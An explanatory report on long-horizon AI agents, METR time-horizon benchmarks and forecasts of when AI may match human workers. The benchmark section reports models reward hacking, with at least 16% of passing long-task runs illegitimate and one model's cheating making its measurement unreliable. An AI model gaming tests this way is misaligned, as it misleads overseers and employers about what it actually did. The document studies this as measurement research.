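# How soon and how fast long-horizon AI agents could spread through the economy and the armed forces

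## What are long-horizon AI agents, and what does it mean for them to spread?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software. Most of today's agents run on a large language model, a program trained first to predict the next word in vast amounts of text and then to follow instructions. The same model can run a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one. In an agent, software runs the model's output as a command and returns the result to the model, which then produces another command. In 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released two early commercial agents: Operator, which uses a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling, and Codex, which does software engineering. Agents can now do some software tasks that take a skilled person days.

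AI could be able to do most work years before most workplaces rely on it, so when such systems might match people across most jobs is a separate question from how long firms and armed forces would then take to adopt them.

The word "agent" has no agreed meaning. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out that even the leading companies emphasize different things. OpenAI's definition focuses on the customer ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), while Anthropic's focuses on the model's control over its own process and tools. Lassiter and Bent prefer to treat agency as a matter of degree. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for agents, is stricter. It requires a language model that keeps a record between interactions, makes plans of several steps, calls outside tools, and acts without a person approving each step. A chatbot with no tools doesn't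 meet that standard, and neither does an ordinary automated script, which has no language model. Many products fall between these and a full agent.

Delegation is the important feature of these agents for economics. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that economists have mostly studied AI as a tool that firms add to production. An agent is more like a contractor, because it takes a general instruction, forms its own plan and may buy or sell things in the process. Delegating to one poses the same problem as hiring a contractor, because instructions, like contracts, never cover every case.

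### One job from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to move its billing from an old system to a new one, which might take an experienced engineer a week. A chatbot can explain how to write the conversion script, but the engineer still has to run it, paste the error message back and try again. The engineer can instead give an agent the goal, access to test copies of both systems, and a list of things it must not touch.

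The agent starts by planning. It lists the tables in the old database, finds out which other programs read them, and orders the work so that customer records go before invoices, because every invoice points to a customer. Then it uses its tools to write a script and run it on the test copy. When it checks the result, the number of customers matches, but the total of unpaid balances is off by a few thousand dollars. The agent searches for the invoices behind the gap and finds that the old system stored refunds as positive numbers with a separate marker, which the script ignored. It corrects the script, clears the test copy, runs everything again and compares the totals. After some days of this, it asks a person to approve the switch.

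*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agents, describes a loop in which an agent infers a next step, invokes a tool, observes the result, and uses it to choose the next step. Much of this depends on software outside the model, which Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call the harness in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of over 1,500 papers. The harness runs the loop, gives the model a safe place to execute commands, stores notes, and retries after a failure. The survey reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, so two companies that rent the same model can have agents of quite different ability.

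A long-horizon task, such as the billing migration, has many dependent steps and would take a skilled person hours, days or longer. Chen and colleagues distinguish the length of a task from two properties of the system doing it: how much text the model can take in at once, and whether information survives from one session to the next. An agent with a short window of text can still get through a long task if the harness keeps summarising what has happened. But Chen and colleagues describe research in which these summaries silently dropped safety constraints given at the start, because nothing in the intervening work had called for them. On the third day of the billing migration, for example, a summary could omit an instruction to leave disputed accounts alone.

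### Why length is hard

Suppose the migration takes 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and one failure ruins the job. The chance of finishing is then 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) calculates the same chance as 90% for 10 steps and 0.004% for 1,000.

An agent that becomes slightly more accurate at each step can complete much longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for how many steps a task can have before the chance of success drops to a chosen level *s*. If the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the limit is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). At 99% accuracy, an agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, that rises to 693 steps. The feasible task becomes ten times longer, although a gain of 0.9 percentage points would barely show on a test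 of short questions.

Repairing mistakes changes the calculation in the same way. If an agent finds and fixes a share *r* of its mistakes before they do damage, a 1% error rate becomes an effective rate of 1% × (1 − *r*). Catching half of the mistakes raises the chance of finishing 100 steps from 37% to about 61%, and catching nine in ten raises it to about 90%, even though the model is no more accurate at any single step. The comparison of balances matters so much in the billing job because the refund error would otherwise have gone into the new system.

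It also explains why an agent may manage a day's work and yet fail at two days' work. The philosopher Toby Ord gives the reason in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). An agent with a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right, and the same for Tuesday's, has only a 25% chance of getting both right. Ord built on this reasoning by assuming a constant failure rate, an assumption he has since withdrawn in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Even so, a job that needs both halves to be right is still harder than either half.

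Real steps are not independent, and Chen and colleagues call the simple calculation "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". One mistake can make later mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues had models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total, and planted false answers in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record held, the more new ones the models made, though models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. A longer task can also lower accuracy before any mistake has been made. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) compared the same opening steps in a shorter and a longer version of a task, using two open models. In all four experiments, average accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version. Much of the drop seems to have come from the longer lists in the prompt.

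At the other extreme, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports an error-free solution to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The error rate per step stayed stable as the number of discs grew, so compounding error doesn't set a fixed limit on what agents can do. But the rules of the puzzle determine whether each move is right, and only some of the work in a billing migration can be checked that way. Tests can show whether totals match, but a misread clause in a customer's contract can pass every test and go unnoticed until the customer complains a month later. The research organisation METR found something similar in the failed runs it reviewed for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes, but agents still seemed to struggle where feedback was unclear or where they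 had to seek out information.

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a human. A horizon of eight hours does not mean that the agent can safely work unsupervised for eight hours.

### What "human-level" means

Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly all tasks at least as well as human workers, but the standard depends on which tasks are counted. An agent that did everything a billing engineer does would be human-level at one job. A wider standard covers all remote work, meaning anything a person can do from home through a computer. The widest adds physical work, such as rewiring a house or turning a patient in bed, which the AI would do with a suitable robot. Success at one job is weak evidence that an AI can do other office jobs, and an AI that could do all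 remote work might still be unable to do physical work.

Researchers use different points along this range. In *A Definition of AGI* ("artificial general intelligence", a common name for much the same idea), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) take a well-educated adult as the standard. They test ten areas of cognition, such as reasoning and memory, and deliberately leave out motor skills. They say their score does not directly predict automation. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) measures agents on remote work projects, but excludes projects that require dealing with the client, so even a perfect score would leave some remote work untested. *Physical AI* (2026) sets the goal as a machine that acts reliably in the physical world across many domains, about as well as capable people.

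Forecasts vary greatly with the definition used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, cites a survey that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task and when labour would be fully automated. The median answers were 69 years apart. A date for "human-level AI" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the question behind it, including whether the machine has to be cheaper than the worker or merely as good.

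### From capability to effect

Several things have to happen before the agent at the billing company changes anything in the economy. First, a model has to be able to do the task, which a developer might show on a sample database. Then somebody has to sell the model as part of a product, with a harness, access controls, a log of every action, a price, and a support line. The company may then decide to use it. This step is called adoption, which is when a person or organisation starts to use a technology.

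Adoption can mean only that an organization has signed a contract. Integration is the redesign of work, data systems and responsibilities that lets an adopter benefit from the technology. For example, a company using an agent for billing must clean up its customer records, decide which systems the agent may enter, and settle who is responsible for a wrong invoice. Costs fall, output rises, or the billing department hires fewer people only after those changes. Diffusion is the spread of adoption and integration through a whole economy or armed force.

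In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a similar sequence, from inventing methods to making products to adoption and diffusion, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it.

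A forecast of one stage is little help in predicting the others, because different things drive them. Capability depends on computing power and training methods. A product sells if it is reliable enough for its price. Adoption depends on budgets, trust and what competitors are doing, while integration depends on the state of a firm's old software and on legal review. Whether jobs change depends on how much more of the work customers want once it gets cheaper. Somebody could predict to the month when agents will handle week-long software jobs and still be wrong by decades about employment. And even if AI research stopped tomorrow, companies would keep finding uses for the models they already have.

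Measurements also need sorting by stage. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that, by May 2026, about a quarter of sampled individual Codex users had made at least one request that a model judged would take a person more than eight hours. This is evidence of adoption but not of economic effect, because a request can fail, or succeed without changing what the user's employer produces.

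People disagree about how closely the stages are linked. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society at a pace set more by human and organisational change than by capability. They say many heads of AI companies believe instead that a sufficiently powerful AI would overcome such obstacles. Long-horizon agents give that belief some support, because much of integration is itself long software work, such as the billing migration. An agent that can do this work removes one of the delays to its own spread, but someone must still decide who is liable for a wrong invoice.

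### Tasks, jobs and general-purpose technology

A general-purpose technology is used in most sectors, improves over time and prompts further inventions. Much of the value of electricity, the standard example, came from machines and factory layouts that people devised after they had the power supply. AI would have to prompt later inventions in a similar way to qualify fully. A single arrival date is of little use for describing the spread of such a technology, because a hospital and a shipping firm need different products and different reorganisation.

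To work out where AI's effects might fall, economists often start with exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Exposure doesn't depend on actual use, so an occupation can be 80% exposed in a country where nobody in it has ever used AI.

Automating a task also does not eliminate the job that contains it. If ten people in a billing department spend 40% of their time matching payments to invoices, and an agent takes over all of the matching, six people could do the old volume of work. If cheaper billing then leads the company to take on two-thirds more accounts, it will need all ten people again. If volume stays flat, the company may cut four jobs, or keep everyone and have them chase late payers. With the same technology, the number of jobs depends on demand for the service and on what else the staff can usefully do.

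That reasoning assumes people will keep an advantage at some kind of work. *Remote Labor Index* raises the possibility that they might not, because an AI able to automate all current remote work would probably have general skills close to a person's and could then automate new jobs as they appeared. Losing tasks is very different from losing jobs while agents do only some of the work, but the difference shrinks as they approach doing all of it.

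### Why the armed forces belong in the same account

Developers of commercial language models sell access to banks, software firms and defence ministries. An agent that can reconcile two billing databases can also reconcile two inventories of spare parts, so an advance in commercial models can serve both commercial and military customers, though they may use it differently.

A firm adopts an agent because it expects to profit or fears losing business to a rival, and customers, courts and regulators can penalize it for mistakes. Armed forces have no sales to lose. They spend money allocated by a government, keep much of their work on classified networks, and must follow the law of armed conflict. They may accept a system that a bank would reject if they fear that an adversary will adopt agents first. But the potential harm from errors gives them a reason for caution, because a commander cannot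 undo a strike the way a billing company can restore yesterday's database.

Agents can spread through much military work that isn't part of carrying out strikes, such as running payrolls, scheduling repairs and writing reports. An autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated, need not contain a language model.

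## How long a task can AI agents finish now?

On the best-known benchmark, AI agents can now finish software tasks that take a human expert about a working week, though only about half the time. When OpenAI's staff delegate research work to agents, the agents finish fewer than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Both results date from November 2026. They differ so much partly because the two groups count different things as a task and as finishing one.

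### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's benchmark starts with a suite of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays people to do the tasks and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents.

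About four people usually attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that stops one very slow attempt from dominating. If one engineer finishes in two hours and another in eight, the task counts as four hours long. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead.

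Next come the agents. METR tries out harnesses on a small separate set of tasks, so that a poor harness doesn't make a good model look weak, and then runs the agent six times on every task in the main suite. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent got a passing score by cheating. How long the agent takes plays no part in the result. (On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people.)

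METR then fits a curve to the successes and failures. The chance of success *P* on a task that takes a human *t* hours is

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, whatever *b* is. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are (h/t)^b, so every doubling of task length divides the odds by the same number, 2^b. Statisticians call this a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time.

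An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.5 hours has even odds of success on a 16-hour task and four-to-one odds on a 3.5-hour task. So (16/3.5)^b = 4, which makes *b* about 0.91, and each doubling of task length divides the odds by about 1.9. The agent succeeds about 65% of the time on an eight-hour task. On a 40-hour task, (40/16)^0.91 is about 2.3, so the success rate is 1/(1 + 2.3), or about 30%. Ord's original assumption of a constant failure rate would give only 18%.

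The curve is less encouraging for users who need reliability, because this agent would reach a 99% chance of success only on tasks of about six minutes or less. Its horizon is therefore 16 hours or six minutes, depending on how much failure the user can accept, which depends largely on what it costs to check the work.

The six-minute figure is an extrapolation, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon for any model. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks. Faulty tasks would also matter far more, because one broken scoring program in a set of 100 tasks would lower a perfect agent's score to 99%.

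An agent with a 50% success rate tends to succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes at the time. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern across the whole data set. When a model attempted a task several times, every attempt had the same result in 83% of cases, whereas the standard curve predicts about 60% if the attempts are independent. A firm that learns which tasks its agent can do may therefore get much better results than the average, but rerunning the agent on a task it has failed often won't help.

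### From minutes to a working week

METR found in its original March 2025 paper that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it slightly more than triples each year.

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks. The new version, *Time Horizon 1.1*, has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed humans on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. On the enlarged suite, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 165 days on the old one. The models had not changed, but the new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

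Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page, lists the figures from METR's data file as of early October 2026. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
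| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

The ranking of the models depends on the success rate. Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50%, but a shorter one at 80%. The intervals are wide enough that neither difference is certain.

The margins of error are widest for the longest time horizons, where METR's test suite was running out of tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally. The suite had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and more of the long tasks had human completion times that were estimated rather than measured. Choices in the analysis also affected the longest estimates more. METR first reported about 14.5 hours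 for Opus 4.6, then found a modelling mistake. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, METR (2026) explained in March. By May, with Mythos Preview, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable; only five of the 228 tasks were that long.

To try to fix this, the update of 20 November 2026 added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that pace holds, the horizon will grow about tenfold in a year.

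Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. In one, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links the weakness to training. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. They can do this easily where a program can check the answer, as in code and mathematics, but nobody has a program that can check the choice of a research direction.

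These abilities are improving too, though it is hard to say how fast. A year ago, METR rated models "clearly below the bar" on the test-design tasks, and it now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Two ratings are too few to show a trend, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### How far to trust the benchmark

METR's curve is based on the assumption that each doubling of the time a person needs for a task makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped this assumption in October 2026 and estimated the shape of the relationship from the results of 26 models.

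Among tasks of two to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the models than the shorter ones. Outside that range, the relationship between length and difficulty was close to METR's straight line. So extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The new curves also gave better predictions for tasks that Nguyen and Fithian had left out when fitting them.

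This mostly affects GPT-4-era models, with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest models the old and new methods nearly agree, and Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth. Their warning about the November figures is more important. They see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same line, so going from two days to a week could again be easy, or it could be much harder.

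METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are another weak point. METR averages only the successful attempts, which makes a task look shorter than it is if the people who gave up would have needed longer. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to allow for failed attempts, and the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all off in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3, up or down. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. However, METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could bias it.

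Cheating is harder to correct for because it is more common on the longest tasks, and the benchmark has few of those. A model cheats, or "reward hacks", when it gets a passing score without doing the work the task was meant to require. In METR's review of early 2026, at least 16% of passing runs on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. If half of all runs at some length pass and 16% of those passes are illegitimate, the real success rate is 42%.

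METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the model's cheating made the measurement unreliable. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, about 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. An employer would naturally use the lowest one, since a faked result is of no use to them. Someone worried about what the model could do if it tried might look at the other two.

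None of these corrections comes close to overturning the main finding. Horizons could be off by a factor of two or three, but the best models of 2023 had horizons of a few minutes, so most of the growth since then would remain. Errors of this size matter much more when comparing two recent models or estimating whether the true figure today is two days or two weeks.

The benchmark can't establish how far its results apply to other work. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and METR found that agents did worse on messier ones. Agents also did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. In other fields, METR found similar exponential trends but horizons of very different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty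 on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to mathematical programming problems, also treats the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark, not as fixed properties of a model.

METR times people it hires who have never seen the task before, so its two-hour tasks are comparable to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the code would often be quicker. A week of work on METR's scale may take the person who currently does the job only a day or two.

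### What happens inside the AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) found that its agents finished 46% of delegated research tasks of two to four hours without intervention, up from 23% in March. The tasks were work that OpenAI's researchers needed done and chose to hand over, so nobody had cleaned up the instructions or made sure that a program could check the result. A task doesn't count as finished without intervention if a researcher had to correct the agent once, even if the agent saved most of a day.

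Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks when watching a model's training for signs of trouble, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs trained models.

An agent with a 16-hour horizon, like the one in the example above, would succeed at about 82% of three-hour tasks of the kind METR uses, and the best agents now have horizons longer than 16 hours. So 46% is much lower than METR's results would suggest. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on those in METR's original suite, which are less difficult and easier to check.

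The 46% also does not necessarily conflict with OpenAI's September announcement about an automated "research intern". In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, the company said it had reached its goal of building one that could do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its definition covers well-defined tasks under human direction. An agent can complete some three-day tasks of that kind and still fail at most of the three-hour tasks that come with a vague request and a large, unfamiliar body of code.

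### Naam's 33-fold gap

The technology writer Ramez Naam has emphasized this shortfall the most. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with internal company data from OpenAI's November report and from the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon (a model card is the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and limits). Naam estimates that at an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

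Those ratios compare each company's data with an estimate for a matching model. Naam also compares the data with the best models available on 1 September, whose 80% horizon he puts at 26.7 hours. Those gaps are much larger, at 133-fold for OpenAI and 177-fold for Google. Dividing 26.7 hours by these numbers gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. These results are strikingly close for two companies with different models and staff.

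Naam answers three objections to his comparison. One is that he inferred the time horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into a single score, instead of using METR's measurements. Converting that score into hours adds a good deal of uncertainty. METR's own figures allow a rough check. Across the models it had measured by the spring, the 80% horizon was between a tenth and a quarter as long as the 50% horizon. If that still holds, a 50% horizon of a 40-hour week means an 80% horizon of four to ten hours, or 20 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Naam's figure of 33 times is within that range, but his figure of 133 times is well above it and probably too high.

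Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, so that data from OpenAI and Google understate what the best agents can do. This could explain some of the 133-fold gap, which compares OpenAI's experience with the best models from any company, but not the 33-fold gap, where the model is meant to be the same on both sides. Outsiders also have little means of testing the idea, because when METR assessed how AI was affecting research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

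The third objection, about impossible tasks, is the most damaging to Naam's figure. Nobody can complete some real requests, because a file is missing or the idea behind the request doesn't work. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible, whatever their length, and the agent from the earlier example handles the rest as well as before. To succeed at 80% of all requests, it must succeed at 94% of the possible ones. Its 80% horizon falls from 3.5 hours to about 46 minutes, while its 50% horizon falls only from 16 hours to about 11. If 20% of requests are impossible, it has no 80% horizon, however capable it is.

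A small share of impossible requests can therefore greatly lower an 80% horizon measured on real work, and could account for much of the 33-fold gap. The benchmark is still a poor guide to how well agents would do an employee's job, because that job includes finding out why a request is impossible and coming back with a question.

The internal data suggest that length matters less in real work than on METR's tasks. If OpenAI's agents have a 50% horizon of a little under three hours and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, *b* is only about 0.5, which means a task has to become four times as long before the odds of success halve. Something other than length must decide many of the outcomes. The difference between checks on training runs and inference code suggests that the kind of task matters. Impossible requests would also weaken the link between length and success, because agents fail them however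 short they are.

Naam also argues that real-world ability is growing much more slowly than the forecasts imply, and his comparison supports this for OpenAI's 80% horizon between June and October. On longer tasks, where success rates are lower, growth is roughly in line with METR's benchmark. Success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46%, which nearly triples the odds of success. That would take a threefold increase in the 50% horizon if *b* is 0.91, or an eightfold increase if *b* is 0.5. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months gives a four- to fivefold increase between March and November. OpenAI's researchers were also giving their agents increasingly complex work during the year, which would hold down the measured success rate even as the agents improved.

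### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* tests agents on 240 real freelance commissions in fields such as architecture, video, animation and game development. Half of the projects took the original professional more than 11.5 hours. The agent gets the client's brief and files. People then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good, with no partial credit for a nearly finished project.

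When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of its projects. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, running at high effort, scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21% in the same comparison.

GPT-6 Astra is one of the models with a horizon of about a working week on METR's tasks. With a 40-hour horizon and the same steepness as in the earlier example, it would succeed at about three-quarters of software tasks that take 11.5 hours. It succeeded at about a fifth of freelance projects whose typical length was also 11.5 hours. Many of these projects call for skills that METR doesn't test, such as judging whether an animation looks right, so both results can be correct.

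People judge every project in the index, so the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is still hard to reconcile with the idea that agents are improving only where a program can check the answer. But clients supply a detailed brief, and judges can see from the professional's version what a good result looks like. METR's staff had neither a detailed brief nor a professional's version when they asked models to invent a useful new test.

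## When do forecasters expect AI to match human workers?

Several forecasters who follow AI research closely now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. In a 2023 survey of the wider field by the research group AI Impacts, the combined forecast for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. These are different milestones, and most of the evidence behind the 2027 date appeared after the survey. Neither forecast covers when employers would start using AI with these capabilities.

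### Surveys and expert panels

AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, asking them to consider feasibility rather than adoption. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% date for machines that could do every occupation was 2116. The 69-year gap between the two 50% dates, mentioned earlier, is hard to defend because occupations are made up of tasks.

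This wording effect is larger than most disagreements between optimists and sceptics. The answers also change quickly. The question about tasks had produced a date of 2060 a year earlier, and after 12 months of news the date was 2047. People who build AI have no special training in forecasting it.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a standing panel of experts how likely they think various scenarios are. In 2025 the average expert gave a 23% chance that by 2030 AI would outcompete any human software engineer and compress years of research into days or weeks, among other feats. The same experts gave a 28% chance to a slow scenario in which AI remains a useful assistant. Each scenario combines several achievements, so it has no median date, and someone who expects AI to surpass human programmers but write mediocre novels has no obvious way to answer.

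Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. Its best-known question is when a single system will be able to both pass a long conversational test and assemble a model car. The median forecast stayed around the early 2030s during 2025. Because assembling the car requires robotics, that date could be right for the question but far too late for office work. Both this median and the panel's answers predate the events that changed other forecasts in 2026.

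### Extending the time-horizon trend

The simplest alternative to asking people is to extend METR's trend. The best models had a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours in November 2026. A work-month is about 167 hours, which is 4.2 times as long, or 2.1 doublings. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 50 times as long, or 5.6 doublings. The dates when models would reach these horizons depend on whether the doubling time stays at its recent 3.6 months or returns to the seven months that METR first measured.

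| Target | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month | 2.1 | 7 months (mid-2027) | 14 months (early 2028) |
| Work-year | 5.6 | 20 months (mid-2028) | 40 months (early 2030) |
| Work-month, real work lagging 33-fold | 7.1 | 26 months (early 2029) | 50 months (early 2031) |
| Work-year, real work lagging 33-fold | 10.7 | 39 months (early 2030) | 75 months (early 2033) |

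The last two rows use Naam's estimate of a 33-fold gap between benchmark tasks and real ones at an 80% success rate. If the gap stays constant, closing it takes five doublings, which adds about 18 months on the fast trend and 35 on the slow one. At a 50% success rate, the gap appears closer to 14-fold in OpenAI's internal data, which would add 14 months on the fast trend or 27 on the slow one. If real-world ability is growing more slowly than benchmark scores, both the gap and the delay will keep growing.

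Requiring agents to succeed 80% of the time, rather than 50%, would add seven to 12 months even on the fast trend, because METR's 80% horizons have been between a tenth and a quarter as long as its 50% horizons. The trend is also based on software tasks. In a field where agents' horizons are a tenth as long but grow at the same pace, every date would be 12 or 23 months later, depending on the trend.

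The largest weakness is that nobody knows how long a horizon an agent would need to match a human worker. Cotra argued in March that it might be surprisingly short. Splitting an hour of debugging among several people is almost impossible, but a year-long software project is mostly a collection of smaller jobs. If agents could consistently do 80-hour jobs, some could manage the project and assign pieces to the others. She doubted that this would fully work, because it might take two months just to divide a six-month project into pieces that workers could do without knowing the whole. If it does work for many projects, the table overstates the wait, because agents could do a year's work without a one-year horizon.

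### Modelling AI that does AI research

A straight extrapolation also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has built the most detailed public model of that process. The group became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people, during 2027.

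The group forecasts three main milestones. An Automated Coder is good enough that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It is the closest of the three to human-level AI as most people would understand it because it could automate all white-collar work, though the definition doesn't require it to do physical work such as rewiring a house.

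The model tracks effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train an AI with the efficiency of the software. AI becomes more capable as effective compute rises. If a developer doubles its computing power and finds a method that needs a third as much computation for the same result, effective compute rises sixfold.

Capable AI then writes code, so researchers can set up experiments faster. It may also improve research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, so researchers learn more from each one. Both make the software more efficient, which raises effective compute and produces an AI that is even better at coding and research.

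Several things slow this loop. Faster programmers do not create more chips, so a shortage of computing power can delay experiments. A better training method also doesn't improve an AI's abilities until someone uses it to train one. The group added this delay to its model in August, which lowered the model's estimate of the chance of very fast progress after the Automated Coder.

The group now relies most on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers, to date the first milestone. An uplift of 1 means no help, so *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) extrapolates the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were that uplift was 2, that this excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months,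 and gives a date of May 2028.

Starting from an uplift of 4 instead of 2 brings the date forward by eight months, and measurements of the uplift disagree. Anthropic's staff reported an average of about 4 in an April survey. An earlier METR study measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The apparent growth among Anthropic's staff, from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, is uncertain because the first figure is the median of a group chosen from the heaviest users and the second is a different kind of average from a later survey.

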